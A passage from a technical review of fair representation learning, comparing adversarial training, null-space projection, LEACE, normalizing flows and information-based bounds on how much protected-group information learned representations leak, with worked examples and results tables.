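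This model makes fair decisions but offers no privacy and no protection against a company that accepts everyone with a positive h₂, which would produce a demographic parity gap of 100 points. An adversary attached to the representation would push the encoder to remove h₂, which would not change any of the original classifier's decisions. The reverse is also possible. The earlier table of 200 tweets had a TPR gap of 20 points even though the decisions revealed nothing about the group.

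### One adversary against null-space projection

Han and colleagues compared adversarial training with iterative null-space projection (INLP), a 2020 method that removes linear traces of an attribute from finished vectors. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then deletes the direction that the classifier uses. If the classifier's weights are w, each representation h becomes

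h − (w·h / w·w) w

For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 10 and w·w is 25, so INLP subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w with every projected vector, including this one, is zero, so the classifier can no longer separate the groups. Another linear classifier may still separate them along a different direction, so INLP repeats the process.

These are averages over ten runs on the tweets in which race was correlated with sentiment during training, as percentages or percentage points:

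| | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Attacker on representation | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

INLP lowered the attacker's accuracy on the representation by 19.0 points but the TPR gap by only 6.7. The adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.3 points but the TPR gap by 18.8. Choosing the model with less leakage would therefore have meant choosing the one with less fair decisions.

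The attacker was linear, which favours INLP, since INLP removes exactly the information a linear attacker uses. A nonlinear attacker might have found more. The INLP row also covers only one setting for the number of projection rounds, and a later paper by Han and colleagues shows that more rounds make decisions fairer but less accurate.

The last column of the table can mostly be calculated from the two gaps. The test set has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets from each group. In the training data, most tweets in African-American English were happy, so a model that relies on this pattern labels too many of them happy. That raises the group's TPR and lowers its TNR, so the groups' rates of "happy" decisions differ by half the sum of the two gaps. For the untreated model the difference is (31.8 + 48.4)/2 = 40.1 points, so an attacker who knows only the decision can reach an accuracy of (100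 + 40.1)/2, or 70.1%, which is what Han and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 66.5% for INLP and 60.4% for the adversary, both close to the measured values.

After INLP, a linear attacker could predict race from the representation (66.6%) about as accurately as from the decisions. After adversarial training, it was about 24 points more accurate with the representation than with the decisions. The adversary had made the classifier rely less on race without removing information about race from the representation.

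### Whether the frozen encoder explains the leak

Han and colleagues partly blame the pretrained DeepMoji encoder, which they kept frozen. A linear attacker recovered race from the encoder's vectors 92.1% of the time. They conclude that adversarial training must also adjust the pretrained encoder to have any chance of producing an unbiased representation.

The frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation, because INLP reached 66.6% despite it. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) also starts from DeepMoji's vectors and passes them through a trainable seven-layer network. This reduced race leakage by 11 to 17 points against a nonlinear attacker and also made decisions fairer. Training the whole encoder isn't enough either, since Elazar and Goldberg did so and still found leakage. Han and colleagues also chose their adversarial weight by accuracy and the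 fairness gaps, so their tuning didn't favour models that leaked less.

DeepMoji itself is the most extreme case in their results. When they merged its emoji predictions into happy and sad, it had the leakiest representation of all the models but the smallest gaps, 0.5 points for TPR and 18.0 for TNR, probably because it had never trained on the data that linked race to sentiment. Its accuracy was only 61.4%, though, so it was not a useful sentiment classifier.

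Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared a wider range of methods on tweets and biographies and found no correlation between leakage and the gaps in performance. The methods included INLP, a diverse ensemble of adversaries, reweighting or resampling the training data, and a model that explicitly uses the protected attribute to make fairer predictions. Because the comparison was between different methods, it does not rule out that strengthening a particular adversary would improve both leakage and the gaps.

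### Adversaries that receive only the output

If fair decisions are the only aim, the adversary needs only the model's yes/no decision, not the representation. It then has four possible rules: always guess group A, always guess group B, guess A after a yes and B after a no, or guess B after a yes and A after a no. The better of the last two has a discrepancy equal to the demographic parity gap. Madras and colleagues point out that training against the best such adversary is therefore equivalent to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty.

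An adversary that also receives the true label can use a different rule for each label, so its total discrepancy is the TPR gap plus the TNR gap. In the earlier table of 200 tweets, an adversary with only the decision would be 50% accurate. If it also had the label, it could predict A whenever the classifier was right and B whenever it was wrong. Those predictions would be correct for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, or 60% overall.

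An adversary that receives only a yes or no has so few rules to choose from that extra capacity, ensembles or restarts can improve it little. A direct penalty would also avoid the risk of an adversary that lags behind the predictor. Most real output adversaries receive a probability instead, which allows more rules but is still a single number for a two-way decision.

An adversary that receives the representation can compute the model's decision and any other decision based on the same vectors. When the adversary is at its best response, its discrepancy is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of all these decisions. In the example with h₁ and h₂, an adversary that receives only the model's output would do no better than chance, while one that receives the representation would recover the group from h₂.

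Madras and colleagues tested this difference on the health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They froze each encoder and trained new classifiers to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that the encoder had not trained on. Nothing in the new classifiers' training encouraged fairness. The researchers added the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates, so 0 is best and 2 is worst. Averaged over the ten tasks, this sum was:

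- 0.16 with an adversary on the representation
- 0.25 with an adversary on the output
- 0.24 with an encoder trained without regard to fairness

The adversary on the representation gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. Its encoder was trained to reconstruct the patient's data rather than to predict the original label, which may account for some of the difference.

The improvement in privacy was small. An attacker identified the age group 76.1% of the time when the model was trained with the representation adversary and 78.7% of the time with the output adversary. Accuracy is a weak measure of leakage when the groups are so unequal, but in both cases the attacker did better than the roughly 74% expected from always guessing the larger group.

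### Limits on fair reuse

Even a perfect adversary cannot guarantee fairness for every later use. Suppose a representation records only whether a job applicant has a degree, and half of each group has one. Every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity. A company then uses it for a job where 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B have degrees. If the company hires everyone with a degree, the groups' hiring rates differ by 40 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues prove that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer will badly violate demographic parity for some population of applicants.

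Equalized odds raises a further problem because it depends on the task. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, while half of each group would renew an insurance policy, regardless of whether they would repay. If a representation predicts both outcomes perfectly, an insurer can use it to offer policies only to people who would repay. Among those who would renew, 60% of group A and 30% of group B then get an offer, so the TPR gap is 30 points.

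Lechner and colleagues prove that if a representation allows perfect predictions on two different tasks, it cannot guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both, unless the groups have equal rates of positive labels on each task. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result for a similar exceptional case. A suitable representation can exactly satisfy seven notions of group fairness when they don't conflict, and approximately satisfy them when they do.

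### Gender in the outputs of image models

The correct answers to a task can reveal the protected attribute. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* measured this in two sets of photographs of people: COCO, where the task is to recognise objects, and imSitu, where it is to recognise actions. An attacker given only the true labels identified the person's gender 67.7% of the time on COCO and 68.3% on imSitu, compared with 50% by chance, so even a perfectly accurate model would leak gender.

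Ordinary models leaked more than their accuracy could explain. The researchers added random errors to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the models' predictions. The attacker was 60.5% accurate on these labels for COCO and 56.5% for imSitu, but 70.5% and 76.9% accurate on the models' outputs. The excess was 9.9 points for COCO and 20.5 for imSitu.

The researchers then trained an adversary on the last convolutional layer. They let it learn to predict gender before its gradient reached the main model. They also tried balancing the data so that each label appeared about equally often with men and women. The F1 score in the table below combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its predicted labels that are correct.

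| Training | COCO attacker | COCO F1 | imSitu attacker | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5 | 53.8 | 76.9 | 40.1 |
| With adversary | 64.9 | 52.5 | 62.7 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data | 63.2 | 42.9 | 74.8 | 33.9 |
| Balanced data, with adversary | 54.9 | 39.0 | 57.5 | 30.4 |

On the original data, the adversary cut the excess leakage to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out the people gave similar attacker accuracies (64.0% and 63.1%), but F1 fell to 41.8 and 22.8. Attaching the adversary to an earlier layer, or to the image itself, was less effective than attaching it to the last convolutional layer.

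Balancing the data did not reduce the excess. The researchers suggest that models use unlabelled objects as cues. For example, if children appear more often in photographs with women and are also common in cooking scenes, a model may use them as a cue for cooking, and its predictions then carry information about gender. Balancing also discarded 73% of the COCO training images and 40% of the imSitu ones, which helps explain the lower F1.

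All these attackers worked from the models' outputs. The results therefore show that an adversary can make predictions less dependent on gender, but not how much gender information remained in the layer the adversary was attached to.

### Why full removal can cost accuracy

Hiding the group completely forces demographic parity on every classifier, so the bound on error rates from the first section applies. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved it by comparing each group's rate of positive decisions with its rate of positive labels. For the loans that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, a lender that approves 45% of each group must be wrong about at least 15% of each. For any shared approval rate r, the errors sum to at least

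|60 − r| + |r − 30| ≥ 30 points

Allowing a demographic parity gap lowers this minimum by the size of the gap. No classifier's gap can exceed Δ, so a classifier that is right about everyone needs a representation with Δ of at least 0.30. When the groups are equally large, the best attacker on such a representation is right at least 65% of the time.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned over $50,000, a difference of 19.7 points. They varied only the adversarial weight. The last column is the theoretical minimum, 19.7 minus the gap. All figures except the weights are percentages or percentage points.

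| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Men's error + women's error | Demographic parity gap | Minimum for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and raised overall error by only 0.9 points. Increasing the weight to 50 raised error by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by 0.4. The theoretical minimum barely changed between these two rows, so it does not explain the extra errors. The heavier weight probably made the encoder discard information useful for predicting income.

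If the groups have equal rates of positive labels, the minimum is zero and fairness need not reduce accuracy. The rates were equal in Han and colleagues' test set, on which adversarial training raised accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg's data were also balanced, so their loss of accuracy on sentiment must have come from their model or its training.

### Leakage among people with the same label

Training against an ordinary adversary is meant to hide the group across the whole population, whereas equalized odds requires hiding it among examples with the same true label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these goals can conflict.

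Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, and a credit score is 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone else. People with the same label all have the same score, so the score can't help predict which group they belong to. But its average is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. A method that removes linear traces of the group from the whole population must make these averages equal, for example by adding 0.3 to every score in group B. People who would repay then score 1 in group A and 1.3 in group B, so the score can now be used to predict the group within each label. He et al. prove that no method can remove linear traces both from the whole population and within each label if the label and the protected attribute are correlated and the representation keeps a linear signal for the task.

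They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. To hide it, they used LEACE, which makes the average vector the same in both groups while changing the vectors as little as possible.

AUROC, the measure of leakage, is the probability that an attacker gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a tube than to one without, so 0.5 is chance. An attacker that knows only the diagnosis scores 0.886, because 88% of the X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax and only 11% of the others do. After LEACE, the attack on the vectors scored 0.804 overall and 0.771 among X-rays with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 on the original vectors. The vectors therefore still reveal information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, though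 a hospital could easily take the overall score as evidence that they don't.

LEACE also reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues then changed the method to equalise the averages within each diagnosis instead, which raised the classifier's score to 0.865 while leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same (0.767). An earlier defence, which subtracts the overall difference between groups, increased leakage within each diagnosis, raising a neural-network attacker's score by 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the untreated vectors.

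The X-ray evidence comes from a single pair of attributes, and few patients had a tube without pneumothorax. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of faces with four image encoders. On average, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the within-label leakage, depending on the encoder. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE does not target.

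A second proof in the same paper applies to adversarial training, although the experiments did not involve it. If the label and the attribute are correlated, a representation that is independent of the attribute must either contain no information about the label or leak the attribute among people with the same label. Making an ordinary adversary stronger therefore cannot guarantee equalized odds, even if it removes all information about the attribute from the representation across the whole population. Giving the adversary the true label, as Madras and colleagues do, directs it at leakage among people with the same label, which is the kind that matters for equalized odds.

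## Bounding the best possible attacker

A successful attacker can raise the lower bound on the statistical distance Δ, but failed attackers do not give an upper bound, however many are tried. An upper bound requires proving what a whole family of attackers cannot do, or calculating what the best attacker could do. Several methods provide one, but each has restrictions, such as which attackers it covers, what form the encoder takes or what data it can handle.

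### Exact removal for linear attackers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that He and colleagues later applied to chest X-rays. It proves that a linear attacker can extract no information about the group exactly when every group has the same average representation. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear attacker's score is a weighted sum, so its average score over a group equals its score at the group's mean. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average score. If the groups share a mean, no linear attacker can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that gives everyone the same score.

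For two groups, let d be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the representation. LEACE changes each vector x to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

The fraction estimates how far x lies along d, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of d. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Deleting the first coordinate would equalise the means and move the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with half the second, which is the best linear estimate of its value. This reduces the average squared distance to 1.5, the smallest for any linear edit that equalises the means.

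Erasure can reduce accuracy on the main task only slightly. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, LEACE reduced a logistic-regression attacker to chance on gender. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the TPR gap fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose again to 15.8 points. Someone who builds a new classifier on these vectors would lose most of the gain in fairness.

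The theorem covers attackers that minimise a convex loss, but not every linear decision rule. In the exclusive-or example, where the signs of two numbers agree in group A and differ in group B, both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Yet the rule "group A if h₁ + h₂ is above 1" identifies the group correctly 75% of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit LEACE. When He and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, a linear attacker trained and tested on the fitting data always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance), as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

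*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats linear removal as a game. A linear adversary predicts the attribute from finished vectors, and its opponent may only delete a fixed number of directions from them. With squared error, a formula gives the solution, which is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. Classification has no such formula, so the researchers let the opponent partly shrink directions instead of deleting them. This makes the game convex for one side and concave for the other, which usually makes a game easier to solve.

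They compared the method with INLP and gradient reversal, again using BERT and the biographies. All figures are percentages or percentage points. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5.

| Model | Attacker on gender | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.3 | 79.1 | 14.5 |
| Frozen, one direction removed | 52.5 | 78.9 | 10.9 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.2 | 71.9 | 9.9 |
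| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9 | 85.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 54.6 | 85.1 | 11.7 |
| Fine-tuned with gradient reversal | 99.6 | 84.9 | 12.8 |

The last row shows an extreme case of the problem Elazar and Goldberg found. The adversary, a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, had close to chance accuracy at the end of training, yet an attacker afterwards recovered gender almost perfectly. Removing one direction from the fine-tuned model cut the attacker's accuracy by 42 points but hardly changed the TPR gap, which is more evidence that leakage and unfair decisions can change independently.

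The protection again holds only against linear attackers, as the earlier results on GloVe word vectors showed. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE was about 100 times faster than this game, so the game is now interesting mainly for its link to adversarial training.

### Solving for the adversary's best response

LEACE and the linear game edit vectors that the encoder has already produced. A related approach still trains an encoder and a main-task model against an adversary, but uses an adversary whose best response has an exact formula, so it cannot lag behind the encoder.

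Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, solved the case where the adversary and the main-task model are both linear regressions. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Write c for the covariance between the inputs and the protected attribute s, and P for the projection onto the directions that the encoder keeps. The adversary's smallest possible squared error is

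Var(s) − ‖Pc‖²

The main-task error has the same form, with its own covariance vector. Suppose this vector is (0.3, 0.3) for the main task and (0.4, 0) for the attribute, and the encoder keeps a single direction. If it keeps the diagonal between the two coordinates, the main-task error falls by 0.18 and the adversary's by 0.08. If it keeps only the second coordinate, the main-task error falls by 0.09 and the adversary's doesn't fall at all.

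The user chooses the smallest error the adversary may reach, and Sadeghi and colleagues then calculate the best encoder directly, without alternating training. For complete removal, Pc must be zero, which is the condition LEACE enforces. Sadeghi and colleagues also extend the solution to nonlinear encoders, but the adversary remains a linear regression on the encoder's output, so the guarantee covers only linear attackers.

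*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) uses a deep network as the encoder and a kernel to make the adversary nonlinear. The encoder's objective already includes the adversary's best response, so in the two-coordinate example, an encoder would gain nothing by moving the group signal from h₁ to h₂. Training converged three to five times faster than with ordinary adversaries. The computation per step grows with the cube of the batch size, so doubling the batch multiplies it by about eight.

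The paper also proves that an approximate adversary can never beat an exact one on both leakage and the main task, but the proof assumes that training finds the best possible encoder, and this method finds only a local optimum. The adversary is also exact only within its own kernel, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that protection against one kernel often fails against another.

### Invertible encoders

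Fair Normalizing Flows, the method that Balunović and colleagues propose, aims to cover every attacker. It calculates how well the likelier-group rule, the best possible attack, would do. That requires the likelihood of each representation in each group, and an ordinary encoder makes this intractable because it can map many inputs to the same vector. Balunović and colleagues instead give each group a its own invertible encoder, f_a. Every representation z then comes from exactly one input x in each group, and its density there is

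(density of x in group a) · |det ∂x/∂z|, where x = f_a⁻¹(z)

The determinant corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 2 in group 1. Before encoding, Δ = 0.5, because half of group 1 lies above 1, where group 0 has no inputs. If f₀ leaves its inputs unchanged and f₁ halves them, group 1's density doubles from 0.5 to 1 and matches group 0's, so Δ falls to zero.

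Once the densities are known, Δ can be estimated by sampling. By the paper's formula, about 22,000 samples from each group are enough to say with 95% confidence that Δ is at most 0.02 above the estimate. The best attacker's yes/no answers are not smooth enough for training, so the encoders instead minimise a measure of the difference between the two densities that limits how large Δ can be.

For categorical data, Balunović and colleagues sort each group's inputs by how common they are and pair them in that order, which requires no training. The earlier encoder's three outputs occurred in 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and in 30%, 30% and 40% of group 1. Pairing them from most to least common gives 50% against 40%, 30% against 30% and 20% against 30%, so Δ falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Relabelling the outputs one for one can't reduce Δ further, because it doesn't change how common each output is.

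This pairing can match people with different main-task labels, which lowers accuracy. A second pairing, made separately within each predicted label, avoids most of that loss but leaves more leakage. The method picks between the two at random, with a probability that the user sets.

On census data with gender as the protected attribute, the method predicted income with 84.43% accuracy, about 1.5 points below the adversarial methods in the same test. The calculated limit on any attacker's accuracy was 61.12%, and the attacker the researchers trained reached 59.56%. These must be balanced accuracies, since always guessing "man" would otherwise score about 67%. Attackers on the three adversarial methods reached between 74.50% and 85.18%. The limit still corresponds to a Δ of 0.22, so the representation leaks some information about gender.

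The accuracy loss was much larger on other data sets. On data about crime in US communities, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. Balunović and colleagues attribute such losses to a strong correlation between the label and the protected attribute. The method also needs each person's group to choose the encoder, and some organisations may not record that information or may not be allowed to use it.

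The main assumption is that the input densities are correct, but Balunović and colleagues had to estimate them. They prove that if each estimated distribution is within a statistical distance of ε/2 of the true one, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. Errors of 0.05 in each group would therefore raise the census limit from 61.1% to 66.1%. Because ε is usually impossible to calculate, they checked the limits by training attackers with two hidden layers, which mostly stayed within them. This is reassuring, but a better attacker might exist. Estimating densities is also much harder for text or images than for the tabular data they used.

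### Information and distance penalties

Other methods add a penalty to the encoder's loss that limits leakage from above. Moyer and colleagues, who wrote *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, limit the mutual information I(z; s) between the representation z and the protected attribute s. If the encoder computes z from the input x alone, then

I(z; s) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | s)

The first term on the right is the information z contains about the input. The second is the information z contains about the input once the group is known. To make the difference small, the encoder should compress the input while keeping details that are not specific to a group. Moyer and colleagues measure the second term by training a decoder to reconstruct x from z and s.

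A weak decoder makes the estimated leakage too high, whereas a weak adversary makes it too low, so with a weak decoder the penalty is too strict. However, the full bound also includes the entropy of the inputs within each group, which is usually unknown. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but without it we cannot tell how large the remaining leakage might be.

Gupta and colleagues instead estimate the second term with a contrastive method. A model must identify which of several inputs from the same group produced a given representation. The better it does this, the lower the upper bound on I(z; s).

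When two groups are equally common, limiting the mutual information between the representation and the group also limits how accurately any attacker can predict the group. By Fano's inequality, an attacker can reach accuracy p only if the representation contains at least 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the group.

| Mutual information | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 51.9% |
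| 0.01 bits | 55.9% |
| 0.1 bits | 68.4% |

The penalty must therefore push the information very low before it gives useful protection. Balunović and colleagues think Gupta and colleagues cannot give a guarantee about the best attacker, because they limit only an increasing function of the parity gap. An increasing function can be inverted, as in the table, so this objection seems too strong. The more serious difficulty is that the information has to be estimated from a finite sample.

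Feng and colleagues (2019) use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's representations would have to move to match the other's. They train a network to estimate it, so their method is still adversarial. Balunović and colleagues point out that the distance limits only attackers whose output changes gradually with the representation. If an attacker's output can change by at most K per unit of distance, the difference between its average outputs for the two groups is at most K times the Wasserstein distance.

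In the earlier example, where a coordinate was 5.00 for every woman and 5.01 for every man, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, so an attacker with K = 1 can barely tell the groups apart. But an attacker with a threshold at 5.005 identifies everyone correctly, so Δ is 1. Multiplying the coordinate by 100 would raise the distance to 1 without adding any information. Since the best attacker usually jumps from one answer to the other at some threshold, a small Wasserstein distance alone does not imply that Δ is small.

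### A high-confidence test with a trained attacker

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of finite samples. The user sets a limit ε on the demographic parity gap and an acceptable failure rate δ. The method either returns an encoder or reports that it found no solution. If its assumptions hold, the probability that it returns an encoder on which some classifier exceeds ε is at most δ.

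The method sets aside part of the training data and proceeds in three steps:

1. Train a candidate encoder on the rest of the data, using an adversary to predict whether it will pass the final test.
2. Freeze the candidate and train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from its representations.
3. Run that classifier on the data set aside and calculate a confidence limit for its parity gap. Return the encoder only if this limit is at most ε.

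Luo and colleagues call the classifier in the second step an adversary, but it is an attacker in the sense used here, because the encoder no longer changes. They justify using it with a theorem. For a yes/no prediction ŷ and two groups, s = 0 and s = 1,

parity gap = |Cov(ŷ, s)| / Var(s)

Suppose 30% of people are in group 1, and the classifier gives a positive prediction to 60% of them and to 40% of group 0. The share of people who are in group 1 and get a positive prediction is 0.18, and the overall share of positive predictions is 0.46. The covariance is 0.18 − 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.042, and the variance of s is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Their ratio is 0.20, which equals the parity gap between 60% and 40%. No encoder can change Var(s), so the classifier with the largest covariance also has the largest parity gap, and we can find the worst possible downstream classifier by searching for the best predictor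 of the group.

The third step might use 2,000 pairs of people, one from each group. If the attacker predicts "group 1" for 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, the gap is 5 points. With δ = 0.1, the confidence interval extends to about 7.6 points, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.08 and fails if ε is 0.04. After a failure, the method doesn't test another candidate on the same data, because with enough attempts one would pass by chance.

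Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of US census records and one of health records, with 20 training runs at each setting and δ = 0.1. The parity gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, including when the downstream task was to predict the protected attribute. The method also returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Six other methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately. But 20 runs are too few to confirm the promised failure rate precisely, because a method that failed 20% of the time would have about a one in five chance of failing no more than twice.

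The weak point is the proof's assumption that the attacker is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they can only train a good approximation. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that a better attacker exists. If the test had used the attacker that scored at chance on MaxEnt-ARL's census representations, it would probably have passed an encoder whose true Δ was at least 0.70. The experiments don't rule out such an error, because they also measured unfairness with trained classifiers.

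One of the six methods, FARE, avoids this assumption by allowing only a finite number of representations. Counting how often each one occurs in each group, as in the example with three outputs, then gives the best attacker. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than ε, and it tended to predict less accurately. Luo and colleagues considered replacing their attacker with theoretical bounds, such as the one based on mutual information, but found them too loose to be practical.

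### The limits of nonlinear erasure

No method yet combines LEACE's simplicity with protection against nonlinear attackers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. An attacker with the key could read it, so Δ would be 1, but a method without the key would have no practical way to find and remove it. Real encoders are unlikely to encrypt anything, but the example shows why a general guarantee is hard to get. Fair Normalizing Flows is consistent with the conjecture because it assumes this kind of knowledge about the data. Recent nonlinear methods reduce what particular attackers can recover, but their results still depend on the attacker, as the earlier example from *Obliviator* showed.

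Even a perfect eraser would protect only against attackers who see nothing but the representation. He and colleagues give an example in which the main-task label and the group are independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of the group, so Δ is zero and no attacker who sees it alone can beat 50%. But an attacker who also knows the label can work out the group every time. This is a realistic concern because labels often accompany shared data. For organisations that worry about nonlinear attackers, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each label, which their own method doesn't provide, or access restrictions and data-use agreements to control who gets the data.
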